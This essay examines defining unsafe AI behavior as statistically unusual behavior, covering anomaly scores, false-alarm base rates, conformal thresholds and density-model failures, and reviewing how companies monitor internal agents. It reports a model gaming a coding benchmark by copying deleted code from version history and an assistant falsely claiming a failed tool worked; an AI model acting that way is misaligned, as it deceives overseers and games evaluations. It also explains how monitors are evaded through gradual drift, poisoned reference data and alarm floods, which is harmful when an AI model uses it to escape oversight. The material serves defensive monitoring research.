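# Out-of-distribution behavior as the definition of unsafe AI

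## What it means to call unusual behavior unsafe

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of statistical methods for recognizing cases that do not resemble the data used to build or test a system. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the reference data, the recorded examples that define what counts as normal. Banks use these methods to spot stolen credit cards, factories to spot damaged parts, and network administrators to spot intruders. Some AI safety researchers go further and define unsafe behavior as behavior that departs from normal. Under this definition, designers record acceptable use instead of listing forbidden acts, measure how far each new case lies from the record, and treat anything far enough away as unsafe.

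*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the plainest statements of this position. Its filter for language models is trained only on harmless prompts, about 40,000 of them. The paper's formal problem statement assumes that each prompt comes from either the distribution of safe prompts or an unknown harmful distribution, which includes adversarial prompts, toxic content and "off-topic queries". A request for a soup recipe sent to a mathematics tutor therefore counts as harmful by definition.

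### The rule and its error rates

The definition needs reference data D, an anomaly score s(x) that measures how far a new case x departs from D, and a threshold t. The rule is then:

unsafe if s(x) > t

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) give the theory behind this definition in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. They assume that normal behavior follows a probability law with density p⁺ (probability per unit of volume), and they define anomalies as the points where that density is low: {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}. Practitioners rarely know the law for a real task, so they estimate it from the reference examples D and convert the estimate into a score that rises as density falls, such as s(x) = −log p(x). They can also use D to set the threshold t, choosing it so that only a small share of the reference examples, say 1%, score above it. The definition does not include harm,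 and one of the paper's examples of an anomaly is a cancer patient who survives for a very long time.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives a very small working version, in which D is 200 harmless prompts. For each prompt, Llorente-Saguer takes the vector of activations inside a language model at the last word and computes its angle to the direction along which the 200 vectors vary most. A new prompt's score is the negative log-likelihood of its angle under a bell curve fitted to the 200 angles. In one small model, the harmless prompts averaged about 1.17 radians, with a standard deviation near 0.27, and harmful prompts averaged about 1.80, a little over two standard deviations away. In a second model family, the harmful prompts had smaller angles than the harmless ones (1.34 against 1.82). The score detected harmful prompts in both cases because it rises with distance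 from the harmless average in either direction. Llorente-Saguer used no harmful prompts in the fitting, but did use them to choose which layer of the model to read.

Three numbers describe how well such a rule works. Suppose a firm scores nine past actions of an email agent. The five harmless actions score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the four dangerous ones score 4, 7, 8 and 10. With t = 6, the rule flags one of the five harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 20%, and three of the four dangerous ones, a detection rate of 75%. Lowering t to 3.5 catches all four dangerous actions but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. The third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on t. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The dangerous action scores higher in 16 of the 5 × 4 = 20 possible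 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A filter can have a respectable AUROC and still perform badly at every usable threshold, so Ganguly and colleagues also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. One version of their filter has an AUROC of 0.994 and a false alarm rate of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. On XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous, the same version has an AUROC of 0.58 and a false alarm rate of 87.6%. I would not take the OffensEval figures at face value, because the harmless examples came from a separate collection of instructions to chatbots, and a detector that had only learned to tell tweets from instructions would also score well.

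### Why define danger this way

An advantage of defining unsafe behavior as out-of-distribution (OOD) behavior is that nobody has to list the harms in advance. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, notes in its tutorial that people use OOD detection when the bad events are varied, rare and unknown until they occur. If there were many examples of each kind of failure, one could train a classifier on them instead. For AI systems, the list of harms is never complete, and an attacker can succeed with a single trick that isn't on it.

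*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case where the approach worked. The researchers compared the actions of several AI models on Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite code that the organizers have deleted from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, spent an unusual amount of effort browsing the project's version history, which still contained the deleted code, and was copying it. After the organizers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The tool had not been set up to look for this kind of copying. A language model acting as judge might well have missed it. When shown a similar trick on another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 called the command "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

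*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same hope with an assistant whose software tool fails and who tells the user that it worked. A guard model (a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe) that was trained only on successful tool calls, all labeled safe, misses the lie. An OOD detector should flag the error message as new. In the paper's experiments, however, this was among the failures where the detectors helped least. The guard model alone caught 0.6% of such deceptions, and the best combination with an OOD detector caught 2.7%.

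### Three claims about the unusual

Calling unusual behavior unsafe can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The *definitional* claim is that "unsafe" means unusual. A single clear counterexample refutes it, either an unusual act that is harmless or a common one that is dangerous. Feng and colleagues found several hundred counterexamples of the first kind. They set a threshold so that 1% of ordinary harmless conversations would raise an alarm, then translated harmless conversations into Swahili. A guard model combined with a detector that measures distance between internal activations flagged 98.4% of the translations. When the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data, the figure dropped to 7.6%. The definitional claim implies that those 20 examples made hundreds of other conversations safe, which is absurd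 because only the detector's reference data had changed.

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the definition, but systems can implement it. In robotics, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a controller that avoids a set of failures. The set includes both the failures that the robot's model can predict and any situation in which the model's predictions become highly uncertain. The paper calls these uncertain situations only "potentially unsafe", but the controller avoids them just as it avoids the predicted failures.

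The weaker, *evidential* claim is that unusual behavior is more likely to be dangerous. An alarm is evidence of danger exactly when the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate, and the ratio of the two is the strength of that evidence. In the nine-action example with t = 6, the ratio is 75/20, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 3.75. The claim is false for a given detector if dangerous cases raise alarms no more often than harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues report such a result themselves. They took pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset and treated the reply human raters preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful, although the "safe" replies themselves contained lists of profanities. They found that no method did much better than chance.

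Feng and colleagues' results mostly favor the evidential claim, though modestly. Across seven kinds of failure that the guard model was not trained on, it caught an average of 38.8% alone and 45.7% with two OOD detectors added, at the same 1% false alarm rate on ordinary conversations. But the strength of the evidence depends on who uses the system. The activation-distance combination caught 44.8% of the failures but flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili, so in a service with mostly Swahili-speaking customers and failures like those in the benchmark, an alarm would be evidence that a conversation was safe.

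An OOD score can also fail to indicate whether an input is OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Dogs belong to none of those classes, but a standard distance score separated them from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. An evidential argument therefore has to show both that a high score indicates something unusual and that something unusual indicates danger.

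The *precautionary* claim is that unusual behavior is a reason to pause and check. Safety engineers have a version that applies even when danger is unlikely. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the conditions for which engineers have specified a system and argued that it is safe. Outside those conditions, nobody can assume the guarantees hold. A traffic-sign reader built for Europe may read a Chinese sign correctly, but no one has shown that it will.

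The precautionary claim would be wrong if checking flagged cases cost more than the losses it averted. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, q the chance that a reviewer recognizes the danger, L the loss averted by stopping it, and c the cost of the check, including the delay. A check is worthwhile if p × q × L > c. If one flagged email in 200 would cost a firm $5,000, and a reviewer recognizes four in five of those, a check is worth $20. If the reviewer approves everything, q is zero and even a perfect detector doesn't help. If p is no higher for flagged cases than for the rest, random spot checks would work as well, unless the firm mainly wants to learn about new situations. The precautionary claim therefore depends on the evidential claim more than it first appears to.

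Zhong and colleagues rely on the precautionary claim alone. Their tool does not predict whether an action is misbehavior, and they warn that "Not every distributional anomaly is misbehavior". They count how many actions a person must read before finding a confirmed problem, and estimate that random sampling would require reading 6 to 23 times as many. Someone still has to sort the alarms, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) had already listed distinguishing negligible nuisances from potential hazards as a research direction. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial filter that groups conversations by topic. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, a security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a benign change in what customers ask, or noise.

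### Input, action and reason

A claim that something unusual happened is incomplete unless it specifies whether the input, the action or output, or the internal reason was unusual. An unusual input may be a strange request or a strange document that the system reads. *TraceAegis* (2025), on agents that use software tools, traces anomalies both to the user's prompt and to tool results, including results that are implausible but not malicious. Mechanistic anomaly detection targets unusual internal reasons, where a model produces an ordinary-looking output through an unusual internal process.

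Unusual inputs and unusual behavior do not always occur together. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and do damage nobody asked for. Its annotators accept a case only if the instruction neither requests nor heavily implies the harmful behavior, so a monitor that checked for suspicious requests would have little to detect. Feng and colleagues' benchmark separates jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), where the prompt itself is new, from extreme flattery and scheming, where the prompts resemble the training data and only the replies are new. Llorente-Saguer's detector takes its measurement inside the model but still evaluates the input, since it scores the prompt before the model has answered.

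### An email agent in four cells

For example, an agent might handle correspondence for a company's finance office. D would be six months of its logged actions, and the score would compare each new action with that log.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual:** s(x) ≤ t, so the rule gives "safe" | The agent sends a long-standing client the monthly statement. **Right.** | The agent forwards a supplier's invoice for payment, as it does thirty times a week. A fraudster has changed the bank details. **Wrong.** |
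| **Unusual:** s(x) > t, so the rule gives "unsafe" | The agent answers its first customer who writes in Swahili. **Wrong.** | At three in the morning the agent sends the payroll file to an unknown outside address. **Right.** |

The rule can err in two ways, by flagging a safe action that is unusual or by missing a dangerous action that is usual. The false alarm rate is the share of all safe actions that the rule flags, and one minus the detection rate is the share of all dangerous actions that it misses. "Unusual" and "unsafe" pick out the same actions only if the rule makes neither error.

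A defender of the definition can reply that the invoice was unusual, since a score that compared its bank details with those on the supplier's earlier invoices would have flagged it. This reply is fair and applies widely. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes harmful requests, some for help with gambling, that are worded unremarkably but are far in meaning from the filter's training data. *AgentHazard* (2026) collects 2,653 tasks in which each step is plausible by itself and the harm often shows only across the whole sequence. Ruff and colleagues use the term "collective anomaly" for a series that is abnormal although every member is normal. Which cell an action belongs in depends on what the score compares and whether it assesses steps one at a time or together.

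But if designers may keep adjusting D and s until the two wrong cells are empty, they need an independent way of knowing which actions were dangerous, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Ganguly and colleagues come close to conceding this. Their filter did well (AUROC 0.98) against an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, but failed on the paired chatbot replies. They attribute the difference to whether the reference data represented safe use. Someone has to make that judgment before the detector can run, and even carefully chosen data will omit some harmless cases, such as the first customer to write in Swahili.

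## Building a record of normal behavior and setting the alarm

Security researchers had to decide what belongs in a record of normal behavior long before anyone kept such records for AI. In the 1980s, administrators of shared computers wanted software to find break-ins because their logs of user activity were too long to read. Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, published the most influential design in 1987, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in the log should reveal security violations.

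Denning's design keeps statistical profiles of users, or groups of users, and of the files and programs they use. A profile might hold the number of failed passwords per hour or the processor time that a program consumes. One of her tests treats a new value as abnormal if it lies more than d standard deviations from the mean of past values. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of normal values outside that range to 1/d². At d = 4, that is at most one normal value in 16, which would still allow many false alarms in a long log.

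Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They chose programs that run with full privileges, because these can do the most damage and behave more predictably than users do. Their data were system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

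open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The software slides a window along the run and records which calls appear one, two and three places after each call. Suppose a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap". Four of its pairs are missing from the record (for example, "open" has never directly followed "open"). A run of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the anomaly score is 4/18, or 22%.

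The researchers built a record for sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and new pairs almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. They then compared other runs with this record. With a window of six calls, the results were:

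| Run compared with sendmail's record | Share of pairs missing |
|---|---|
| Break-in that overflows sendmail's memory | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Break-in that uses an option to append mail to a file | 4.1% |
| Break-in through an old "decode" mail address | 0.3% |
| Mail-forwarding loop (a mistake, not an attack) | 1.8% |
| Seven other ordinary programs | 4.8% to 32.1% |

The method found traces of every break-in, a real achievement for something so simple. But a threshold low enough to catch the "decode" break-in would also flag the forwarding loop. The experiment also did not measure a false alarm rate. Whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, the researchers added it to the record, so normal mail was guaranteed to score zero. They wrote that they would still like to study sendmail on a mail server in regular use.

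### Abnormal and malicious

By 2010 researchers had published many papers on detectors of this kind, but very few organizations ran them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on network monitoring, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal behavior. Errors also do more harm in network security than in a shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can compromise a whole network. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that it is hard to form a stable picture of what is normal, and researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing their detectors.

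Sommer and Paxson's best-known point is about the "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what its operator needs to know. The detector reports that some activity differs from what came before, but not whether it is an attack. Deciding that depends partly on local policy, which the report doesn't include. File-sharing software may break the rules at a bank and be ordinary at a university, though a statistical profile of the traffic would look the same in both places. The forwarding loop is an example of this gap, since its score of 1.8% correctly measured how much it differed but was within the range of the real attacks.

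They advised designers to narrow the task by deciding which attacks the detector is for, explaining why those attacks should look different in the chosen data, and then examining individual alarms to see whether the explanation holds. Forrest and colleagues had offered such an explanation. An intruder who replaces part of a running program with new code will probably make system calls in an order that the original program never used. By the same reasoning, they expected to miss race-condition attacks, in which the intruder seizes a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, because the program makes its normal calls throughout. They also didn't expect to detect someone who logs in with a stolen password. This is good engineering, but the designer again has to say in advance what harm will look like.

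### Whose behavior, over what period, for which tasks

The seven ordinary programs in the table, which included a web server and a tool for listing files, all scored higher against sendmail's record than any of the break-ins did. Nothing was wrong with these programs, and they scored high only because they were not sendmail. A record describes what is normal for a particular person or thing, so the same action can be normal for one and abnormal for another.

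The narrowest choice is a separate record for each user, program or AI agent, which some commercial monitoring products now offer. A narrow record can reveal that a payroll clerk has started reading engineering files. A record of the whole company would hide this, because somebody in the company reads engineering files every day. But a new user has no history, so the designer must use a profile from similar users until the new user has enough history.

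The period the log covers matters too. If the log for a finance office's email agent runs from January to June, it contains no year-end accounts, so the agent's ordinary work in December will look strange. A five-year log would include the year-end, but also suppliers, software and procedures that the firm has since abandoned, so a dangerous action that resembles an old procedure would not trigger the alarm.

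Splitting the record by task raises a similar difficulty. If the agent handles both payroll and customer complaints, and the log pools them, attaching the payroll file to an email counts as normal. Someone could then trick the agent into attaching that file to a complaint reply, and this may raise no alarm. Separate records would catch this if the software can identify which task the agent is performing. But if the software infers the task from the agent's actions, it may classify the agent as doing payroll once the agent opens the payroll file.

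### Contamination and drift

Everything so far assumes that the record contains no harmful behavior. Any harmful behavior in the record is treated as normal, a problem called contamination. Its effect depends on the method. In a record like Forrest's, which stores the set of permitted patterns, a single copy of an attack makes its patterns permanently acceptable.

The damage is less obvious with Denning's test. Suppose an agent sends about 10 files a day to outside addresses, with a standard deviation of 2. At d = 4, the alarm sounds above 18 files. Now suppose the log covers 100 days, and on one of them a thief used the agent to send 500 files. The mean rises only to about 15, but the standard deviation jumps to nearly 49, so the alarm sounds only above about 210 files. Using the median and a similarly robust measure of spread would solve this problem, because one day in a hundred hardly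 changes a median. It would not help detect a fraud that has gone on every day since the log began.

An attacker can also contaminate a record deliberately, by teaching the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this among the weaknesses of anomaly detection. It is easier to do if the system keeps learning, and most systems have to, because normal behavior changes as users take on new jobs and firms install new software. This change is called drift. Forrest and colleagues made no provision for it in their first system, and the subject is still unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, names tracking drift as one purpose of monitoring AI systems after release, and describes best practices and validated methods for such monitoring as nascent.

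The usual remedy is to update the record, but then a harmful change can go undetected if it is gradual. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the agent sends 20% more files in a day than its average over the previous 30 days, and someone who controls the agent raises the number by 1% a day. Each day's total is then at most about 16% above the average, so the alarm never sounds, and after a year the agent is sending nearly 38 times as many files. With a frozen record, the alarm would have sounded on the 19th day and every day after that, but it would have done the same if the increase had come from ordinary business growth.

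A firm can keep a frozen record of normal behavior alongside the one it updates over time, and have a person approve each change to the frozen one. This is probably the best available compromise, though it relies on that person's judgment.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A score of 1.8% or 22% means little until someone chooses a threshold. Conformal p-values are one principled way to do so. They come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. The designer sets aside n reference cases that played no part in fitting the score, and scores them. For a new case with score s,

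p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The system raises an alarm if p ≤ α, where α is the false alarm rate the designer will accept. The five harmless email actions in the earlier example scored 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. If these are the reference cases, a new action that scores 8 has one reference score above it, so p = 2/6, or about 0.33. A new action that scores 10 has none, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17.

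If a harmless new case comes from the same process as the n reference cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ties only make alarms rarer). Its chance of landing in the top k places is therefore k/(n + 1). The alarm sounds only if it lands in the top α(n + 1) places, rounded down, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This holds for any distribution and any way of scoring cases, good or bad.

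That argument doesn't involve dangerous cases, so it doesn't show that the system will detect them. It would hold even if the score were a random number. The system would then flag a share α of the harmless cases, as intended, and the same share of the dangerous ones.

The false alarm guarantee also requires new harmless actions to come from the same process as the recorded ones, so it fails when behavior drifts over time. Even without drift, it covers only the overall false alarm rate, not the rate for each kind of message. If 1% of a firm's harmless messages are in Swahili, a detector could flag all of them and nothing else and still meet a false alarm target of 1%.

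The formula also determines how much reference data a strict alarm needs. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with five reference cases no action can score below about 0.17, however bizarre it is. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires n + 1 to be at least 100,000. The designer also wants the record to be recent and narrow, which is rarely possible at that size. An email agent that logs 200 actions a day would take 500 days to supply 100,000 cases, and a firm that wanted separate records for 20 tasks would need two million.

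Even 99,999 cases are barely enough. The alarm then sounds only when a new score exceeds the highest score in the reference data, so a single case sets the threshold. The false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is an average over all the reference sets the designer might have collected. For the set actually in use, there is about a 5% chance that the rate is more than three times the target.

Contamination makes this worse. If one session in 100,000 is harmful and nobody has cleaned the log, a reference set of 99,999 sessions has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful session. If that session has the highest score, its score becomes the threshold, and later attacks will raise an alarm only if they are stranger than it was.

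### A million sessions a day

One in 100,000 may seem an absurdly strict target. It follows from the base rate, meaning how common dangerous cases are among all cases. Suppose that a company's agents run a million sessions a day, that 10 of them are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

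Only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. An alarm is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of harm by 90, but those odds were only about 1 to 100,000 to begin with. Ignoring the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy, and benchmarks encourage it. If half the sessions in a test set were harmful, the same detector's alarms would be right 99% of the time.

For half the alarms to be true, there must be as many false alarms as true ones. With 9 true alarms, the false alarm rate has to be 9/999,990, or about 9 in a million.

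| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 50% |

Detecting more of the harmful sessions hardly raises the share of alarms that are true. If a detector caught all 10 harmful sessions at a false alarm rate of 1%, only 10 of its 10,010 alarms would be true.

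Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using a small office network that logs a million entries a day and has two daily intrusions that affect ten entries each. If the detector catches 70% of the intrusive entries and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of the alarms are true. He compared published tests with that standard. The results he classed as anomaly detection had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other detectors came close, including two that, like Forrest's, had learned from records of system calls, though he cautioned that their results were hard to generalize. Those tests are more than 25 years old, but newer figures are not obviously better. At the 2.0% false alarm rate that Ganguly and colleagues report for offensive tweets, a million sessions a day would produce 20,000 false alarms.

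A detector may still be useful even if only one alarm in 1,100 is true. By the earlier cost rule, if a check costs $20 and the reviewer recognizes four dangers in five, checks pay for themselves when stopping a harmful session saves more than about $28,000, and some AI agents could do far more damage. But 10,000 checks a day would cost $200,000, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms is unlikely to keep recognizing that many dangers. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

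Waiting for more evidence can reduce the burden. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. If a second alarm about the same user were independent of the first, the two would multiply the odds by 90 × 90 = 8,100, and about 7.5% of such double alarms would be true, compared with 0.09% of single alarms. But real alarms are seldom independent, because whatever made a harmless user look strange on Monday, such as an unfamiliar language, will probably still be there on Tuesday. Waiting also gives an intruder more time.

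### Who reads the alarms

AI companies now face this base-rate problem with the agents that do their internal work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how separate AI models, called monitors, read transcripts of what the agents did and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do. The monitors need not compare an agent's activity with a record of past behavior, but the base rate limits them in the same way.

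Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, collected the companies' published figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Even the lower rate is over 100 times the 9 in a million worked out above. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered and summarized the rest.

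So the detection rate that matters is the share of attacks that the whole chain catches. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept half of those, and reviewers recognized 80% of what reached them, the company would catch 36%. The companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harm that a misaligned AI might do. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the flagged ones reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reaches human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

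Offline review happens after the agent has acted, so an alarm can limit the damage but can't prevent the action that triggered it. GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection. The figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected vary widely. Anthropic says that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At 50 transcripts a week, a sudden surge of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

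Reviewers' time is only part of the cost. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, notes that agents are expensive to run and that monitoring them can cost a similar amount. A company that wants fewer missed attacks can lower the alarm threshold, but it must then pay for more filtering, more reviewers or both.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the human reviewers too, by planting flaws in the agents' work and counting those that neither the monitors nor the reviewers notice. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests can measure the detection rate, which a conformal threshold does not guarantee. However, GovAI warns that synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones.

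## Probability density as a measure of the unusual, and why it fails

A conformal threshold limits false alarms whatever the anomaly score is, so whether a detector catches anything dangerous depends on the score. The simplest score is Ruff and colleagues' −log p(x). To compute it, the designer fits a generative model to the reference data. Such a model learns a probability distribution and can produce new examples from it. Christopher Bishop suggested this approach in 1994 to keep neural networks from making predictions about inputs unlike their training data. Researchers long doubted that anyone could fit a good enough model to data as complicated as photographs. By 2018 they had models that could produce convincing images and compute densities for them, so they could try Bishop's suggestion properly.

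### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested density as a measure of the unusual with an image generator called Glow. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and other common things. Then they computed densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in an image (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colors = 3,072). A lower figure means a higher density.

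| Images shown to Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single color | 0.589 |

The house numbers were more normal by this measure than the photographs Glow had trained on. The gap of about 1.08 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A typical house number therefore has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, a factor with nearly a thousand digits. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently found the same thing in *WAIC, but Why?*.

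Nalisnick and colleagues found that two kinds of generative model besides Glow also gave house numbers higher densities than the photographs the models were trained on. Averaging the densities from five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping training earlier would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST). But a Glow trained on house numbers gave photographs lower densities, as one would expect.

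The density score is much worse than guessing at detecting house numbers. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow, where guessing would give 0.5. Flagging high densities instead of low ones would raise the AUROC to 0.917. But because the ordinary score separates random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, the reversed score would rate every noise image as more normal than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

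Medical software that identifies bacteria from their DNA will constantly encounter unfamiliar ones, since an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 250-letter fragments of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Density separated the new classes from the old with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unfamiliar bacterium could get a high density because of that share alone, even if its DNA had none of the patterns that distinguish the familiar classes.

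### The densest point is not a typical one

Part of the surprise comes from an intuition that works in one or two dimensions, where the densest region is also where most of the data are. In many dimensions this stops being true. Take a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the center, the log density is

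log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − r²/2

The density of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the center, where the distance r is 0. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so nearly every sample has r² close to 1,000 and r close to √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The natural log of the density falls by r²/2, so at r² = 1,000 it is 500 lower than at the center. This makes the density at the center about 10²¹⁷ times as high.

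Samples rarely fall near the center because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows with the 999th power of its radius. Doubling the radius from 15.8 to 31.6 divides the density by about 10¹⁶³ but multiplies the shell's volume by more than 10³⁰⁰.

In information theory, the *typical set* is the region where −log p(x) is close to its average. That average is the entropy, H. For a batch of N cases, the set contains every batch that satisfies

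| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the designer picks. For one draw from the Gaussian above, the condition reduces to |r² − 1,000|/2 ≤ ε. With ε = 50, the typical set is the shell between radius 30.0 and radius 33.2. It contains about 97% of samples and excludes the center.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers, much like the center of a high-dimensional Gaussian, have high density under Glow but lie outside its typical set. That would explain why a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers. It would also fit the single-color images in the table, which have the highest density of all but don't look like typical photographs.

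### Megabytes and logarithms

Which data points have low density also depends on the scale used to record them, even in one dimension and even if the model is perfect. Suppose the sizes of an email agent's attachments follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 megabyte, so that p(x) = e^(−x). The least dense 5% are the files larger than 3 megabytes. Now suppose the designer records the logarithm of the size instead, y = ln x. The files and their probabilities stay the same, but the density becomes x·e^(−x), and the least dense 5% are now the files below about 42 kilobytes together with those above about 4.8 megabytes. A 3.5-megabyte file is therefore an anomaly only when sizes are recorded in megabytes, and a 20-kilobyte file only when they are recorded as logarithms.

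This happens because density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others. If f is an invertible map to new coordinates, then

density at f(x) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant measures how much f expands the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed how far one can push this. Under mild conditions, a designer can pick any continuous positive score, provided it stays above some positive minimum, and find coordinates in which the density equals that score at every point. Choosing the constant score 1 makes every case equally dense, so that neither low density nor typicality can single anything out. They also proved that in two or more dimensions one can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as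 it was. An invertible map loses no information, so they argue that it should not change which cases are anomalies.

In their most vivid example, they generated a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all shades of black, with a few white ones scattered among them. A viewer would call the white pixels anomalous, but they have the same density as the black ones. They are about a thousand times rarer, but they also occupy a thousandth of the volume of color space. A density score would flag only one particular shade of dark gray, which a viewer would hardly notice.

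*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) analyzes similar failures in searches for a rare signal among background events. In one case, the new coordinates leave no low-density region of the background in which to look for the signal, so the search finds nothing.

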